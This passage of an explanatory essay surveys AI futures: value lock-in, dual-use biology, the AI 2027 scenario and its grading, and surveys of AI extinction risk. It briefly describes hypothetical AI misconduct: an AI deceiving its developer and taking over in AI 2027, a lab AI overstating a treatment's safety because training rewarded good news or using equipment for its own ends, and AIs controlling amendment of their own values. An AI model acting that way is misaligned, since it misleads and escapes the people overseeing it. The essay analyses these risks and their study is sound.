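An oppressive regime wouldn't have to conquer the world to last. Amodei points out that several rival powers could each be too strong for the others to defeat while all of them oppressed their own people. But nobody knows how far AI would reduce the chance of such a regime collapsing, and the four tools don't remove the danger of a coup by the few people who can give the AI orders.

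### Lock-in of poor values

Lock-in means that a state of the world has become very hard or impossible to reverse. It can happen without a tyrant, for example if well-meaning people build AI systems to uphold aims that seem right to them, and those systems go on to run important institutions and train their own successors. Later generations may then be unable to change those aims, even if they come to see them as wrong. If European governments had had such technology in 1750, they might have made slavery permanent.

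Developers already write down values for AI. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of principles that it calls a constitution, and Amodei expects Claude to apply them in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic can rewrite the document and retrain the model, so these values aren't locked in. This practice would become much more dangerous if the AIs that followed such a document also controlled whether anyone could amend it.

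Some rules, such as a ban on torture, are worth making hard to change, because a society that can revise everything can also abolish its best protections. So it has to choose which rules to entrench, and it may choose wrongly.

### One technology, three outcomes

Fast progress in biology could lead to cheap cures for everyone, cures for only a few people, or engineered pandemics. Suppose an AI learns to predict how any change to a virus would affect the people it infects. This would help vaccine designers, but also someone who wanted to make a virus deadlier.

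If the AI doesn't do what its controllers intend, it is already dangerous in the laboratory. It might exaggerate how safe a treatment is because its training rewarded it for reporting good news, or it might use the equipment for its own purposes.

Letting more people control the AI widens access to both cures and weapons. If one company controls it, that company can set the price of every cure, but it can also refuse dangerous requests. If anyone can run the AI without safeguards, every country can develop its own vaccines, but anyone planning mass murder can get expert help. A compromise is to restrict access to the AI and share what it discovers. The public could help choose which diseases it works on, and any factory could make the resulting drugs.

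The order in which diseases are cured depends on the owner's aims. A disease with 100 million patients who can each pay $5 is worth $500 million in sales. One with 100,000 patients who can each pay $50,000 is worth ten times as much, so a company that wants only profit would cure the second and might never cure the first. Amodei is more hopeful about medicine than about many other technologies, because people generally use new drugs once they exist. But he adds that poverty and inequality will affect whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places.

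Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a drug with unexpected side effects, although some patients will already have suffered, but nobody can withdraw a virus once it is spreading. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, 410,000 people will be infected after two months, and 1.7 billion after four if nothing slows the spread. A vaccine designed in a day would come too late for most of those people if it took four months to make and distribute.

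Amodei therefore expects attackers to have the advantage for now. He recommends safeguards on the models, early detection, better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. Protective equipment and air disinfection are especially useful because they can work before anyone has identified the virus. To provide cheap cures for everyone, people need good biology, but they also have to share the cures widely, keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers, and prepare defences before an attack.

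### What *AI 2027* can and can't test

The best-known scenario about superhuman AI is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research in 2027 and then finds signs that its AI is working against it. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and replaces the AI with one that people can monitor. The world then becomes rich, but a small committee holds enormous power and, as in the first ending, most people have little say.

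Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | In June | By October |
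| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They conclude that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which happens during 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing and staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

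The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters combined their results. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, which mostly grew as expected. The choice of baseline matters too. METR's time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' own model but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, though they reported results that went against them.

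*AI 2027* did well for such a specific forecast, and it wasn't Kokotajlo's first success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario he wrote in 2021 as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That judgment isn't neutral, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also helped write *AI 2027*. People may also pay attention to Kokotajlo partly because his earlier guesses came true, while they have forgotten forecasters whose guesses failed.

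The grading can't show which ending is more likely, because both follow the same version of 2025 and a correct prediction about that year supports them equally. One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The narrow lead is the result most relevant to power, and it counts somewhat against one company pulling far ahead.

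Other forecasts have the same gap. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four that nobody can judge yet. The wrong one, that open models would fade, also matters for how widely AI spreads.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

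A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but also less likely to come true. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

Readers often find a detailed scenario more likely than a general one, because details make it easier to imagine. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations for any reason. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break after an invasion would also count as a break for any reason.

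A general kind of outcome can have a substantial chance of happening even if each specific scenario leading to it is almost certainly false. If there are 20 separate routes to a catastrophe, only one of which can happen, and each has a 1% chance, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. A critic who finds a flaw in one scenario therefore removes only one route. But a writer can't defend the general claim just by imagining more routes, because the total depends on how likely each one is. Scenarios are most useful for finding the steps that matter, such as a company's decision whether to slow down after discovering that its AI had deceived it.

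### Whose interests the stories serve

O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that stories about superintelligence give power to the people who tell them. He notes that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology. If AI could save or destroy the world, its makers seem indispensable, huge investments justified, and ordinary regulation trivial. He thinks predictions of human-level AI within 5 to 20 years are especially convenient because the date is near enough to attract money but far enough away to postpone accountability. Meanwhile, governments give less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by a computer.

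Some of what Dario Amodei writes in his essays could benefit Anthropic, the AI company he runs. He urges the US government not to sell advanced chips to China, which could protect democracies but would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His forecast that AI will help cure diseases makes the company's product seem more valuable. But he also lists AI companies among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, which he admits is awkward for him to say, and calls for close scrutiny of them.

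A storyteller's interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make the story false. Such interests also can't explain every warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which would ruin the companies that O'Sullivan accuses of profiting from fear. His argument about attention is stronger, since a minister who spends a year on extinction has less time for working conditions. But some measures help with both problems. A law that gives outsiders access to company records and lets courts halt a harmful system could protect warehouse workers now and later apply to an AI that threatened many more people.

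## Surveys and forecasts of how good or bad the outcome will be

Scenarios don't have to include probabilities, so researchers survey people to find out how likely they think good and bad futures are. AI Impacts has done this the longest, with four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

### What AI researchers expect

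AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers predate the Hugging Face break-in and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

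| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of human extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (for any "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

In one survey question, respondents assume that machines have become better than people at every task and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from 2016: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. Experts in an earlier poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*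 (2016), were more pessimistic, giving about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

Most researchers are hopeful but unsure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

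AI Impacts also asks directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% for three versions of the question combined.

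### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the extinction question. Its *FAQ* lists the 2023 wordings.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The middle version of the question got the highest median, although it names only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to disaster. The forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's study made the same mistake when they judged a specific scenario involving Poland more likely than a broader one that included it. Adding a 100-year limit should also lower the answer, but the median stayed the same.

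The format of a question can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, gave a group of people the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than other researchers. It also seems unlikely that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would write 5% rather than 0% or 1%.

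Forecasts of dates are just as unstable. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ by almost 70 years.

"Disempowerment" also covers more than death. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the risk respondents assign to literal extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest the share is small.

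### Why the mean is higher than the median

Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.4%, and the two highest estimates account for about four-fifths of it. If the most worried researcher changed their estimate from 80% to 20%, the mean would fall to 10.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

For the general question in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher is right and wants to weight them all equally. A headline that reports only one of these figures can make the survey seem reassuring or alarming.

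### Who replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmism. This is a reasonable worry given the response rate of 10 or 15%. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of the people AI Impacts wrote to, rather than the 51% in the 2024 sample.

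A bias that large seems unlikely. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they had no obvious reason to take part out of fear.

Self-selected samples give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, though the question was worded slightly differently.

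Even researchers who take extinction seriously may worry more about other things. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, around 70% in authoritarian control of populations, and only 46% in powerful AI with badly set goals. So researchers seem to worry more about how people will use AI than about what AI will do by itself, at least over the 30 years the question covered.

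### Experts and superforecasters

Few AI researchers have a record as forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared experts with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate predictions. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%.

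The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading others, but the gap hardly closed. FRI then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks of reading and discussion. By the end, the worried group's median forecast was still 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the two groups had disagreed because they had different information, sharing it should have brought their forecasts closer. It mostly didn't, which suggests that they disagreed about how to judge the evidence, such as how much weight to give an argument about something that has never happened.

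Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey made a similar error. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, but three years later Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, with a mathematician directing the work.

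This record makes the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe less reassuring, since extinction by 2100 would probably require fast progress. But it doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates are right, because someone can foresee rapid progress in mathematics and still be wrong about whether it leads to disaster. FRI found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and opinions about long-term risk.

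On at least one measure, superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even the superforecasters expected progress to slow, however. All three groups predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would handle tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours at the same success rate, up from 1.5 hours in April. If that length kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach about 6 hours.

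Experts also disagree about the benefits. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises FRI's regular panel, in which the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the US in 2040. The least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

His summary also repeats a mistake from FRI's report by giving the average expert's chance of very rapid progress by 2030 as 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. FRI corrected its report after a reader complained.

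### What the public expects

The American public is much more pessimistic than AI experts about AI's effects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. That October, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to escape human control. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

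With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the 53% is only two or three points. It is much harder to know what people meant. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, and some respondents may never have thought about the question before. The result is good evidence that many Americans are uneasy, but it can't be compared directly with the researchers' 10%.

Support for restrictions is high in some polls. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. The institute campaigns for regulation, so the wording of its questions matters.

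These polls provide much less information about concentrated control. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may or may not also fear that one company will control it perfectly. The estimate of a 23% chance that a tiny group ends up in charge is one writer's judgement, so it can't replace survey data on this question.

### What insiders say

In September 2026, several well-known researchers gave estimates after Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in protest. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also cautioned that "nobody knows how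 to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

These figures look like the researchers' median, but they refer to different events.

| Source | What has about a 10% chance | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No time limit |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
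| More than 270 experts, for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Within five years |

A 10% risk every decade would add up to about 65% over a century, so Hinton is far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. The MIT experts' threshold is much lower, because a single cyberattack could meet it by causing $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

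*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates with Hinton's would make no sense because they come with different conditions.

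These people differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Hubinger sees models that outsiders can't test, but his work matters more if the danger is great. His warning could make Anthropic's products seem more powerful, as O'Sullivan would point out, or lead to rules that cost the company money. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has less to gain but also sees less of the newest systems. Coxon gave up his job, which is evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right. His claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public is second-hand, and they may dispute it.

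Some critics of the predictions that AI will cause human extinction also have relevant expertise. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the predictions are too vague to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that a lethal virus is far harder to make than to design. His expertise is a good reason to doubt that route to extinction, but it doesn't cover the others.

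Newspapers are also more likely to quote a researcher who says 70% than one who says 1%. Systematic surveys give a better idea of how common each opinion is and can include people who refuse to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60 and 80%, others thought it was low, and others still said nobody knows enough to estimate it, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

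### Opinion and probability

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against thousands of outcomes, as rain forecasters can with theirs, and even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. If humanity survives until then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the experts 97%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then favor the superforecasters by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

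Agreement among forecasters wouldn't show that they were right either, because people can agree by copying one another. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but the models were probably trained on the same writing, including reports of these surveys. Human experts also read one another's work, so a thousand similar answers may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

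Surveys can establish the spread of informed opinion. AI Impacts' results refute both the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously and the claim that most AI researchers expect it. But they don't provide a measured probability that a government could use the way it uses the failure rate of an aircraft engine.
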